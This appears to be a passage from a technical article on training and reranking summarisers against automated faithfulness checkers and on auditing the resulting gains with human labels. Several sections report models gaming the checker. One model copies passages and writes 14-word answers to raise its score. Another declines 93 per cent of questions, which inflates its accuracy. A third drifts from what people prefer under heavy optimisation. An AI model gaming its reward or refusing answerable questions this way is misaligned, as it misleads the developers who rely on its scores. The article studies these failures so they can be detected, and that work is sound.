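The selector, the researchers' own method, used a checker that they had retrained on human labels. It took the outputs of the four BART models and chose the one that copied least among those the checker passed. The chosen summaries copied less than ordinary BART's and were slightly more faithful. However, with 200 summaries per model, each rating has a standard error of up to 2.5 points, so the selector's position above the curve on Gigaword could be luck. It was also above the curve on a second dataset, of how-to articles, which makes luck less likely.

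A summary copied from its source can still contain errors. Suppose the Harwick report continued: "Councillor Sam Pell proposed the closure. The councillor said the roof was unsafe." A summary might copy "Councillor Dana Orr voted against the closure" followed by "The councillor said the roof was unsafe." Both sentences are word for word from the source, so a checker that checks each sentence separately would pass them, but together they wrongly imply that Orr called the roof unsafe.

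In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) found at least one such problem in 30.3 per cent of 1,600 summaries by 16 systems that only copied. Most were less serious than the Harwick example, such as a "he" with nobody to refer to. References to the wrong person or thing occurred in 3.9 per cent of summaries, and false links between statements in 1.1 per cent. Scores from FactCC, DAE and QuestEval had almost no correlation with the problems that people found (0.05 to 0.17). The summarisation systems are now out of date, and modern LLMs rarely build summaries by joining whole copied sentences. The result still matters for a candidate that gets its high score by copying, because sentence-by-sentence checkers are likely to be unable to detect its remaining errors.

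### Saying less, or saying it vaguely

A summary can't be wrong about something it leaves out. *TrueBrief* (2026), which presents a method for training small models to summarise faithfully, reports that faithfulness scores fall as summaries get longer. It warns that very short summaries can score highly but be of little help. Its main measure is therefore the average of a faithfulness score and a completeness score.

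A summary can also score well by being vague. If the source supports "the repairs will cost £400,000", it also supports "the repairs will cost several hundred thousand pounds" and "the repairs will cost money". Weakening a supported statement never makes it unsupported, and weakening an unsupported one may make it supported. A model can therefore protect its score by leaving out figures it might get wrong. This is sometimes the right thing to do, and the checker is correct to count the vaguer summary as faithful, as a careful reader would, but faithfulness is only part of what the team wants from a summary.

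But shorter summaries do not always score better. A summary can be short because it omits things or because it packs a lot into few words, and checkers may treat these differently. When Mujahid and colleagues condensed existing summaries without changing what they claimed, AlignScore's ratings dropped sharply on court judgments, and both versions of SummaC were affected less. Checkers were also less reliable on sentences that combined material from many parts of a document. Skilled summarisers condense a lot. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, human writers compressed their sources more than any of the LLMs did on average and were more willing to rearrange them. A candidate model that learned to write like them could score lower than one that left out the difficult parts.

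## What happens when summaries are reranked or models trained against a checker?

Some researchers have reranked summaries or trained models against a checker and found that human readers judged the resulting summaries more faithful. Others have raised the checker's score with little other improvement. Reranking is easier to study than training because the summariser stays the same and only the choice among its outputs changes.

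### Reranking with entailment models

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) were the first to rerank summaries with entailment models, in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*. Their summariser and checkers are long out of date, but crowd workers judged the results, so the experiment measured how reranking affected real errors. The researchers used the averaging formula that SummaC later adopted.

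They collected five alternative summaries for each of 200 news articles, and workers marked each summary as correct or incorrect. For 107 of the articles, the five included at least one of each kind. The summariser's own first choice was wrong for 42.1 per cent of these articles. Five entailment models then reranked the alternatives:

| Checker used to rerank | Top summary incorrect | Articles improved | Articles made worse |
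|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | – | – |
| DA | 51.4% | 13 | 23 |
| SSE | 45.8% | 18 | 22 |
| ESIM | 39.3% | 23 | 20 |
| InferSent | 38.3% | 24 | 20 |
| BERT | 28.0% | 25 | 10 |

Each of these articles had a correct summary among its candidates, so a perfect checker would have reduced the error rate to zero. BERT came closest, with 25 improvements and 10 setbacks. A split that uneven would arise by chance less than one time in 50. ESIM's 23 improvements and 20 setbacks could easily be due to chance.

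Falke and colleagues then tried ESIM on 100 new articles, with 100 alternative summaries for each, but did not have the BERT model available for this test. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26 to 29 per cent, because reranking fixed 11 summaries and spoiled 14. If reranking made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about two times in three. The test therefore does not prove that ESIM did harm, but the small gain on the first set of articles did not carry over to the second. The test also cannot separate the effect of new articles from that of a longer list of alternatives, which is riskier with a weak checker.

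One article reported that a house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. One summary sentence correctly said the home was built for Fraser and his wife, while another wrongly said it was built for inspection. All five models gave the wrong sentence an entailment probability of at least 96 per cent, and only BERT gave the correct sentence a higher probability.

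### Reranking by one checker and scoring with others

Without human readers, the next best test is to rerank with one checker and score the results with others. Chaudhury, Swaminathan and colleagues (2022), in *X-FACTOR*, did this with several checkers and the summariser PEGASUS. For each article they generated several summaries and kept the one with the highest score. These are the average scores before and after they reranked with FactCC (each checker has its own scale, so only changes within a row are comparable):

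| Checker | XSum, before | XSum, after | CNN/Daily Mail, before | CNN/Daily Mail, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 32.6 | 45.1 | 42.5 | 65.1 |
| SummaC | 22.9 | 23.0 | 38.2 | 42.4 |
| CTC | 78.6 | 78.5 | 87.0 | 88.1 |
| FactGraph | 19.3 | 20.0 | 78.0 | 80.5 |

On XSum, the FactCC score rose by more than 12 points while the other three barely moved. A team that looked only at FactCC would have reported a large improvement that didn't appear in the other scores. On CNN/Daily Mail, the other scores rose by 1 to 4 points. This is more encouraging, but checkers share some biases. For example, most give higher scores to copied wording, so several scores would rise together if reranking merely picked summaries that copied more.

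Nobody rated the reranked summaries, and one that the paper prints as a success looks doubtful. In the part of the article that the paper quotes, United Nations officials warn that genocide and ethnic cleansing could engulf South Sudan. PEGASUS had added an unsupported comparison with the Second World War. FactCC instead chose a summary saying that the civil war "has been described as" genocide and ethnic cleansing, although the officials warn only that these could happen.

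Chaudhury and colleagues set aside any result in which the same checker both reranked and scored the summaries. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization Using Minimum Bayes Risk* (2026), which reranks summaries by consensus, does the same and reports small but significant gains on XSum.

### People's preferences rise and then fall

Reranking can only choose among summaries the model already writes, whereas training changes what it writes. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI study of early GPT-3-style models, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed how people's opinion of the summaries changes as this kind of training continues. Their checker was a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, so it measured general quality, of which accuracy was only one part.

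The researchers used reinforcement learning to train summarisers towards a high reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. By varying the penalty, they produced a series of summarisers, from lightly to heavily optimised. People then compared each one's summaries with the Reddit users' own.

Light optimisation made people like the summaries more. With heavier optimisation, people liked them less, though the reward model still predicted improvement. Eventually, the summaries it scored higher were the ones people thought were worse. Gao and colleagues later fitted formulas to this rise and fall, but in this experiment people judged the summaries.

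The same method worked well when the researchers optimised less heavily. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the Reddit users' own summaries 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate example summaries. Raters also judged the summaries from models trained this way to be more accurate, although coverage of the post improved most.

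Part of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries. Controlling for length reduced the preference for their summaries by about 5 points. The reward model also favoured longer summaries. When a person improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 76.4 per cent for human judges.

### Training for entailment: the best case

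The strongest evidence that training against a factuality checker can work comes from Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They started with T5 models trained on XSum, a dataset of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. These summaries often contain facts that the articles do not, and models trained on them learn to add such facts too.

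The checker was an entailment model with 11 billion parameters. Slightly simplified, the reward for a summary $y$ was

$$\text{reward} = (1-\alpha)\,\log P(\text{entailed}) + \alpha\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{trained}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{start}}(y)$ and $\pi_{\text{trained}}(y)$ are the probabilities that the starting model and the model in training assign to the summary. The second term is a penalty when training has made the summary more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the term's weight. The entailment model doesn't measure whether a summary is useful, so without this term training could move towards any text that it rates as entailed.

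Suppose the checker gives one summary a probability of 0.5 and another 0.95, but the trained model is ten times more likely than the starting model to write the second. The second summary's reward is 0.35 higher than the first's with $\alpha$ = 0.1, but only 0.05 higher with $\alpha$ = 0.2. With $\alpha$ = 0.3, the second summary's reward is lower than the first's.

Roit and colleagues trained one model with each of the first two values. (The lightly penalised model also sampled its words more randomly, so $\alpha$ was not the only difference.) For comparison, they trained another on only those example summaries that the checker accepted. Three raters then judged each model's summaries of 100 articles. They had to reject a summary for any slight deviation from the article. For the largest models the results were:

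| Training | Passed the checker | Attributable to the article, by raters | Contains the important content, by raters | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 21.7 |
| Filtered examples | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 20.7 |
| Reward, strong penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 20.1 |
| Reward, light penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 17.7 |

The light-penalty model's pass rate rose by 31 points and its human attribution rating by 29, so almost all of the gain was real. The attribution ratings have margins of error of 5 to 6 points, far smaller than the improvement. People also found its summaries more concise and better at picking out the important content.

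A team that trusted the checker would have reported 94.7 per cent for the trained model, but raters accepted only 56.6 per cent of its summaries. Even if every summary that raters accepted also passed the checker, raters would have rejected about 40 per cent of those that passed. Before training, that figure was at least 57 per cent, so a pass had become more trustworthy but was still not very reliable.

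The checker rejected only 5.3 per cent of the light-penalty model's summaries, while raters rejected 43.4 per cent, so it could have caught at most about an eighth of the summaries that raters rejected. For the original model, it could have caught up to half. (These limits are approximate because the checker's rates come from the full test set and the raters' from 100 articles.) A second round of training against the same checker would therefore have had far fewer flagged summaries to correct.

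Raters rejected 39 of the light-penalty model's 100 summaries by majority vote. The problem in 28 of these was a small addition, mostly a name, number, place or job title that was not in the article. One article mentioned a Kevin O'Malley without saying what he did, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. The checker had accepted most of these additions. Roit and colleagues suspect that it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the article. If so, training would do nothing to discourage an unsupported detail that matched that knowledge.

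The researchers also picked out 60 summaries for which the checker's verdict had flipped during training with the strong penalty, nearly always from fail to pass. In 27 the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced something specific with something broader. For example, a summary that said two astronauts had "landed in Florida" later said they had "returned to Earth". In 16 the main claim had changed, and some summaries had changed in more than one way. The model had often become more faithful by saying less. Raters did not seem to mind, but they were judging single-sentence summaries, which have less detail to lose than a summary of a long report.

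When Roit and colleagues trained T5 models of three sizes with the same settings, the checker's pass rate rose for all three. The two larger models' summaries stayed roughly their original length, but the smallest model, with 220 million parameters, ended up writing summaries half as long as the human-written examples, despite the drift penalty. The researchers suggest that a small starting model is a poor anchor because it does not assign an especially low probability to very short summaries. The collapse was not inevitable, since a version of the small model that raters evaluated had an attribution rate of 38.3 per cent.

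### A checker reward for answers from source passages

More recent language models start from a much higher standard, and training against a checker can affect them differently. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) studied a related task, in which a model answers a question from passages found by a search. As in summarisation, the passages should support every statement. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model accepted.

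The researchers divide a model's sentences into those it copies from the passages and those it writes itself. If the passages support a share $s_c$ of the copied sentences and $s_a$ of the others, and the model copies a share $\rho$ of its sentences, its score is

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

In an existing collection of texts labelled by humans, 1.9 per cent of copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2 per cent of the rest. At those rates, a model that copied 40 per cent of its sentences would score 91.9 and one that copied 80 per cent would score 96.0, even though both would be equally accurate when writing their own sentences.

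Qwen3.5-9B, a model from 2026, learned to do just that. Its results on one set of questions, in per cent except for length, were:

| Training | Sentences that pass | Copied text | Words per answer | Questions declined | Correct short answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Checker reward | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| Reward with drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
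| Reward with copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

The plain reward produced a nearly perfect score and 14-word answers. A drift penalty like Roit and colleagues' stopped the copying, but the model declined more questions. A penalty for copying made it decline most questions, and many of the sentences it did write were empty, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

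Pham and colleagues then redesigned the reward. A sentence earned credit only if the passages supported it, the question alone did not, and the model had not copied it. They also compared each sentence with other sentences instead of giving every sentence the reward of its whole answer. In a test of Llama-3.1-8B, another open model, on questions that call for long explanations, human annotators found 24.8 per cent of sentences unsupported after training, compared with 33.2 per cent before.

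The redesigned method had a lower average checker score than the standard reward with a drift penalty (90.6 against 92.7, across four models and five sets of questions). But two LLM judges rated its answers about as good as the untrained models', and rated the standard method's answers as worse. Choosing between the two methods by checker score would have meant picking the one whose answers the judges rated worse.

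### Open-ended answers and the need for extra rewards

Most current work on factuality training uses open-ended question answering rather than summarisation. The model answers a question, such as who somebody is, without a source text, and the checker searches the web for evidence. The results apply only partly to summarisers, because a model answering from memory can also stray off topic or decline to answer. But the rewards have the same basic form, the share of claims that a checker supports.

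Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe how a model can exploit a score based on the share of its claims that are correct. An answer with a single correct claim earns a perfect score, while one with fifty claims is likely to contain an error, so the model learns to say less. Rewarding it for including more facts can lead it to add correct but irrelevant ones. When the researchers asked an early version who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could say more about immigration law. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

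The researchers, most of them at Meta, therefore added terms for detail and relevance:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,[\text{better than the reference answer}]$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the number of all claims, as counted by a faster version of the checker VeriScore. The last term adds $\mu$ if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one by the untrained model. Using Llama-3.1-8B, they trained versions with different combinations of terms. The table shows averages over six sets of questions, with GPT-4o judging how often each version's answer beat the original model's:

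| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Support and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with the most accurate claims gave the least helpful answers. Compared with rewarding support alone, adding relevance to the reward lowered accuracy by less than 2 points and raised the win rate by 11 points.

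Rewarding support alone did not make the answers less detailed, although the researchers' argument predicts that it would. The reason may be the 1 in the denominator, which is there to avoid division by zero. It creates an incentive to say more, because an answer with one correct claim gets a reward of 0.5, while an answer with nine correct claims and one error gets 9/11, or 0.82.

Chen and colleagues say they had no one check the answers because of the cost. For the final evaluation, they used a different judge than in training, and the original VeriScore instead of their fast version. This guards against a model that has learned one judge's quirks, but not against errors that both versions of VeriScore make.

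### Five methods on one base model

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five published training methods for open-ended and short factual answers, including Chen and colleagues'. They rebuilt each method in its original setting, but could not fully reproduce any of the published results. They then retrained all five on Llama-3.1-8B and gave them the same tests. Almost none of the methods significantly improved on Llama-3.1-8B without that training.

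One of the two exceptions was a method called FAITH. On biographies, 37.2 per cent of its claims were both supported and relevant, against 28.3 per cent for the untrained model. But it made only 0.6 claims per biography, because the average length of its answers had fallen from 274 words to 3. Its training examples were short answers to quiz-like questions, and the model had learned to give brief answers before the reinforcement learning began.

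The other exception was Chen and colleagues' method, which gained 0.017 on a 0-to-1 measure that combines the accuracy and number of relevant claims in biographies. This is a small fraction of the published improvement, but Amatya and colleagues ran only 400 training steps, about 11 per cent of the original number, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Their result is therefore weak evidence of what the full method can do.

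The clearest hollow gain came from a method called KnowRL. Its reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that would be right with probability $p$ can expect $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$ points for trying, so declining pays better whenever $p$ is below two thirds. The researchers tested the version that KnowRL's developers had released on 500 hard questions:

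| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 10.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct answers | 9 | 2 |
| Accuracy on questions attempted | 2.0% | 5.7% |

The reported accuracy nearly tripled while the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Declining to answer may well be better than guessing wrongly, but the gain is then in caution, which an accuracy figure does not show.

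Amatya and colleagues also say the rewards encourage filler, meaning claims that are true but irrelevant. With Chen and colleagues' reward, answers with more filler did score higher, and 36 per cent of the retrained model's biographies contained some. However, every method that answered at length included filler in between 36 and 46 per cent of its biographies. The reward clearly allows filler, but the evidence that this short training run caused any of it is weak.

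A method called FactAlign produced one success among these failures. Its released model made about as many claims as the model it started from, with 19 per cent fewer unsupported claims and 6 per cent more supported ones, so it had not simply become briefer or more evasive. The score fell when Amatya and colleagues used the same method to retrain a different, smaller model without the general training data that the developers had mixed in.

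### What separates real gains from hollow ones

Falke and colleagues' first experiment gives the cleanest evidence that the strength of the checker matters, because only the checker changed between runs. Reranking with BERT removed a third of the errors, while reranking with DA added more. Stiennon and colleagues found something similar when they used different measures to pick the best of many summaries. As the number of candidates grew, human preference stopped rising sooner, and at a much lower level, with ROUGE than with any of their reward models.

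However, a general benchmark may not identify the stronger checker. SSE was more accurate than InferSent on ordinary entailment questions, but it made the summaries worse while InferSent made them slightly better. A newer, larger model may not be the better checker either. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) tested LLM judges against human verdicts on whether articles supported their summaries. The best judge's correlation with the verdicts was 0.50, while a metric trained on similar data reached 0.59. Some teams combine checkers instead, as *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) does to create training preferences.

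It is harder to say how far to optimise. Stiennon and colleagues' curve suggests stopping early, but in Roit and colleagues' experiment, choosing the less optimised model would have given up more than half of the improvement in human ratings. Pham and colleagues' plain reward nearly doubled copying within the first half of training. The score rose in all of these cases, so a team cannot find the right stopping point by watching it.

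The starting model may explain part of the difference. Roit and colleagues' summariser had learned from its training examples to add unsupported facts, and raters rejected almost three quarters of its summaries. Deleting an invented detail raised the checker's score and made the summary more faithful. This may be why training helped even though more than half of the summaries that initially passed the checker were wrong. In Moya and colleagues' small simulation, training under such conditions did harm from the start.

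Summaries from current LLMs contain fewer obvious errors to remove. When Roit and colleagues trained on Reddit posts, where the starting model already passed 94.1 per cent of the time, the pass rate rose only to 99.4 per cent, and they did not have people check whether that gain was real. Qwen3.5-9B also started with a high score, and the easiest way to raise it was to copy passages and write less. Most summarisation teams today have models closer to these than to the XSum model, so they should expect smaller gains than Roit and colleagues got on XSum, and look harder at what their model has given up to achieve them.

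The four studies in which people judged the outcome could detect whether optimisation helped, though they disagree about whether it does. A second automated judge is a weaker substitute for human raters than it seems. In Gehrmann's test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict on 89 per cent of summaries, while the human raters agreed with each other on only 73 per cent. If a team trained a summariser against one of these models and evaluated it with the other, the second would probably also miss many of the errors the first had missed.

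Chen and colleagues report a large, 23-point rise in supported claims, but every judge in the study was a language model, so the result remains unsettled. They call human checking prohibitively expensive, citing an estimate of four dollars per long answer. At that price, checking 200 answers from each of two models would cost about 1,600 dollars, which is modest for a project that trained on 40 high-end graphics processors.

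## How does a held-out human audit show whether the gain is real?

When the winning model scores several points above the one it would replace, part of the difference may be checker error. Running the same checker on more documents will not show how much, so people have to read the summaries. In a *held-out human audit*, they judge summaries from both models that played no part in selection or training. The team then compares the change in the checker's score with the change in the share of summaries that people find faithful.

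If the checker score and the human rating rise by similar amounts, the gain is real. Roit and colleagues' best news summariser gained 31 points from the checker and 29 from human raters. If only the checker score rises, the team has mostly selected for checker error. Model B, a hypothetical model developed to score well on the checker, scores 7.2 points above model A but is 2 points less faithful.

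### The audit step by step

Suppose the news publisher is about to replace its current summariser with the highest scorer. Its audit could run like this:

1. The team freezes the winner, including its prompt and decoding settings, and only then draws new articles at random from those the product is handling. Nobody has tuned anything to these articles, so the result is free of overfitting to the development set. They also match the intended use, which the development set may no longer do.
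2. Both the winner and the current model summarise every article. Some annotators are stricter than others, so a rate of 88 per cent means little by itself. When the same people judge both models, their strictness affects both rates.
3. A colleague removes the model names and scores and shuffles the summaries. This prevents annotators from going easy on the new model or trusting a high score.
4. Annotators split each summary into claims and mark each one as supported, contradicted or not found, copying out the source passage they relied on. This guards against skimming, and against accepting a claim because it happens to be true.
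5. They record important omissions separately, and grade each error by the harm it could do. Otherwise a model could win by saying less, or by swapping many trivial errors for a few serious ones.
6. Two people label each summary independently, and a third settles disagreements. This catches individual lapses.
7. The team adds an extra batch of the winner's highest-scoring summaries, because the errors that the checker misses are likely to be among them.

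Separate labels can reveal differences that an overall rating would hide. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, clinicians rated summaries by an LLM and by physicians on several five-point scales. The LLM's summaries scored 0.16 points lower on completeness, 0.38 lower on correctness and 0.44 lower on patient safety. Few studies assess harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for medical summarisation, cites a review of 30 studies in which two tested their systems on external data and one analysed the risks to patients.

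The team has to weight the extra batch when it calculates an overall error rate. Suppose 20 per cent of the summaries in the winner's top-scoring tenth are unfaithful, compared with 11 per cent of the rest. A random sample of 300 would contain about 30 from the top tenth, and an extra 100 would make that 130. Pooling all 400 would give an error rate of 14 per cent, but weighting each group by its true share gives 12 per cent. The highest-scoring summaries here are the least faithful, which would be a reason not to rerank with that checker.

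### How many summaries people need to read

For two models with true faithfulness rates $T_1$ and $T_2$, the number of summaries needed from each is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[T_1(1-T_1)+T_2(1-T_2)\right]}{(T_1-T_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that exists. The formula assumes that the two models summarise different articles:

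| True rates | Summaries per model |
|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | about 200 |
| 90% and 85% | about 680 |
| 92.5% and 90% | about 2,000 |
| 90% and 88% | about 3,800 |

Few teams can label as many summaries as the last row requires, but refuting an inflated score takes far fewer labels than ranking two close models. With about 180 summaries from each of models A and B, a typical 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in faithfulness would run from −8 to +4 points, and the interval would have an 80 per cent chance of excluding the 7.2-point gain in the score. The team would still not know which model was more faithful, but it would have good evidence that most of the gain was not real.

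A team may also want an upper limit on the rate of a rare, serious error, such as naming the wrong person as a suspect. If 1 per cent of summaries contained such an error, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Finding none in a sample of 300 therefore gives an upper limit of about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Finding one would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

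Having both models summarise the same articles usually reduces the number needed. Some articles are hard for every model, and a paired design stops the luck of the draw from giving one model more of them. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the models' true rates and $d$ the share of articles for which exactly one of the two summaries is faithful. Then the number of articles needed is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

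Suppose model A fails on 10 per cent of articles and model B on 12 per cent, including 6 per cent on which both fail. Only A fails on 4 per cent and only B on 6 per cent, so $d$, the share on which exactly one model fails, is 10 per cent. Testing both models on the same articles then requires about 1,950 articles, compared with 3,800 for each model if they are tested on separate sets. If the models' errors were unrelated, $d$ would be 19.6 per cent and pairing would not reduce the number of articles needed per model.

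*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) measured the benefit of pairing on six sets of human-rated machine translations. The variance of the estimated difference between two systems was on average 16 to 181 per cent higher with unpaired samples than with paired ones, depending on the dataset. Pairing helped for nearly every pair of systems. The benefit may differ for summaries. Pairing also saves reading time if one person judges both summaries of an article, but the annotator knows the article better by the second summary, so the order needs to be random.

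### Correcting a large automated run

The publisher may have checker scores for 7,700 summaries and human labels for only 300. The human labels give an unbiased but imprecise estimate, and the checker scores give a precise one that may be biased. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) gives an example of the same problem with 100 human labels and 5,000 automatic ones. There are two common ways to combine the two estimates.

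One uses the checker's pass rates. Let $a$ be the share of faithful summaries that pass and $b$ the share of unfaithful ones that pass. A model with true rate $T$ then has the score $S = aT + b(1-T)$, and solving for $T$ gives

$$T = \frac{S-b}{a-b}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which statisticians have used since the 1970s. For model A, with pass rates of 95 and 40 per cent and a score of 89.5 per cent, it gives (0.895 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40), or 90 per cent, the correct figure.

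Applying A's pass rates to B might save money, but it can give the wrong result. B's score of 96.7 per cent would become (0.967 − 0.40)/0.55, or 103 per cent, whereas B's own pass rates of 99 and 80 per cent give 88 per cent. A team would at least notice that 103 per cent is impossible. If B had scored 93 per cent, A's pass rates would have given a believable 96 per cent.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correction remains valid when the human labels come from a different mix of examples, provided the checker's pass rates depend only on whether an output is correct. Selecting for a high score favours models that violate this condition, and training against the checker can cause a model to violate it.

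*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which a judge's pass rates differed between two models, though the task was answering exam questions rather than summarisation. On biology questions, $a-b$ for one LLM judge was 0.09 when it marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 when it marked those by Qwen 2.5 7B. Correcting both models with the same pass rates produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. In a simulation where $a-b$ was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was worse than no correction. Fiedler recommends measuring $a-b$ separately for each model before trusting any corrected comparison. For the publisher, this means labelling some of the selected model's output.

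Even with the right pass rates, the correction can be very imprecise. A random sample of 300 of B's summaries would contain only about 36 unfaithful ones, so the estimate of $b$ would be rough, and dividing by 0.19 multiplies any error by about five. The corrected rate would have a standard error of about 5 points, compared with 1.9 points from counting the faithful summaries among the 300. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. They also provide a way to narrow it by labelling more of whichever kind of example, correct or incorrect, adds most to its width.

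The other method is *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced for combining a small labelled sample with many machine predictions. It needs no assumptions about how the checker makes its errors. The estimate is

$$\hat{T} = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(h_j-\lambda f_j\right)$$

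Here $f$ is the checker's verdict and $h$ is the human verdict, each 1 for faithful and 0 for unfaithful. The first sum covers the large set of $N$ summaries without human labels, and the second covers the small set of $n$ summaries with them. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula is the checker's pass rate on the large set plus the average of $h - f$ on the small set.

Suppose the checker passes 96.7 per cent of B's unlabelled summaries. Of the 300 labelled summaries, it passes 291 and people accept 265. The estimated acceptance rate is 96.7 + 100 × (265 − 291)/300, or 88.0 per cent. The human labels alone would give 88.3 per cent. The formula gives a slightly lower figure because the checker passed more of the labelled summaries (97.0 per cent) than of the unlabelled ones, which suggests that the labelled sample was a little easier than average.

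The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate relies on the checker. At zero, the estimate uses only the human labels. Giving a poor checker too much weight can make the estimate less precise than the labels alone, so *PPI++* (2023) introduced a way to choose $\lambda$ from the data. With the best weight and many unlabelled summaries, the share of human labels that the checker saves is about the square of the correlation between its verdicts and people's. This is 29 per cent for model A and 12 per cent for model B. With 7,400 unlabelled summaries, 300 human labels would give the same precision as about 420 labels alone for A, but only 340 for B. The checker is also less useful in the audit when a model has learned to score well on it.

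The same method can estimate the difference between two models if $h$ and $f$ become differences between their verdicts on the same article. Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested it on the translation data. When they used only an LLM judge's scores, their 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true difference about 30 per cent of the time. Adding human labels brought that share close to 95 per cent, and the intervals were narrower than with human labels alone. They warn that with few labels, the standard significance test can produce too many false positives, and they suggest a permutation test as a safer alternative.

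For a typical publisher, prediction-powered inference is the better choice because it uses the human labels directly and avoids dividing by a small difference in pass rates. But it requires the labelled summaries to be a random sample of the model's output, so the extra batch of high-scoring summaries can be included only if they are weighted.

### How reliable are the annotators?

These calculations treat human labels as correct. If annotators instead accepted 97 per cent of faithful summaries and 20 per cent of unfaithful ones, a true gap of 2 points between models would be measured as 1.5, and detecting it with unpaired samples would take about 6,700 summaries per model instead of 3,800. Errors that affect both models equally make an audit less sensitive, but they do not favour the wrong model.

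Before their reranking experiments, Falke and colleagues tested how many crowd workers they needed. Two people from their lab labelled 50 summaries, sentence by sentence, and 14 workers labelled the same sentences. The researchers merged the workers' labels with a statistical model that gives more weight to reliable workers. They then compared the merged labels with the lab's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was already substantial with three workers. It levelled off at 0.74 with nine, so more workers would have added cost but little accuracy. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from mistakes in the lab's labels.

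Longer summaries are harder to judge. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of at least 150 words and found that 73 per cent had no human evaluation of these long summaries. It also compared two ways of judging the same 120 summaries of stories and biomedical articles. Annotators either rated a whole summary or marked each clause as supported or not, with the share of supported clauses as the score. Clause-level marking reduced the standard deviation between annotators' scores for a summary from 18.5 points out of 100 to 6.8 on the stories, and from 11.8 to 7.3 on the biomedical articles. Both methods ranked the summarisers in the same order, but clause-level marking gave narrower confidence intervals.

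Krishna and colleagues also found that annotators could save time by marking a random half of the clauses. This gave rankings of summaries close to those from full marking (Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89), although annotators' scores varied 30 to 40 per cent more. Partial marking suited the summarisers of the time, which made many errors. A good modern summary may have only one false clause, and someone who reads half the clauses will miss it half the time. A publisher that counts wholly faithful summaries therefore needs to check every clause, but can save money by auditing fewer summaries.

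Highlighting the source sentences most likely to support a clause did not help either. Annotators' accuracy in finding deliberately inserted errors was 93 per cent without highlights and 92 per cent with them, and the median time per clause rose from 41 to 48 seconds. Highlights saved time only on the first few clauses of a summary. Most annotators considered reading the whole source essential, and several also searched it for keywords.

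These timings give a rough estimate of cost. With 300 articles, two models and six clauses per summary, each annotator would check 3,600 clauses. At 41 seconds per clause, this would take about 41 hours. Two annotators at 20 dollars an hour, the top rate in the study, would cost about 1,650 dollars. News articles are shorter than the stories in the study, so the publisher might pay less, although specialist material would cost more.

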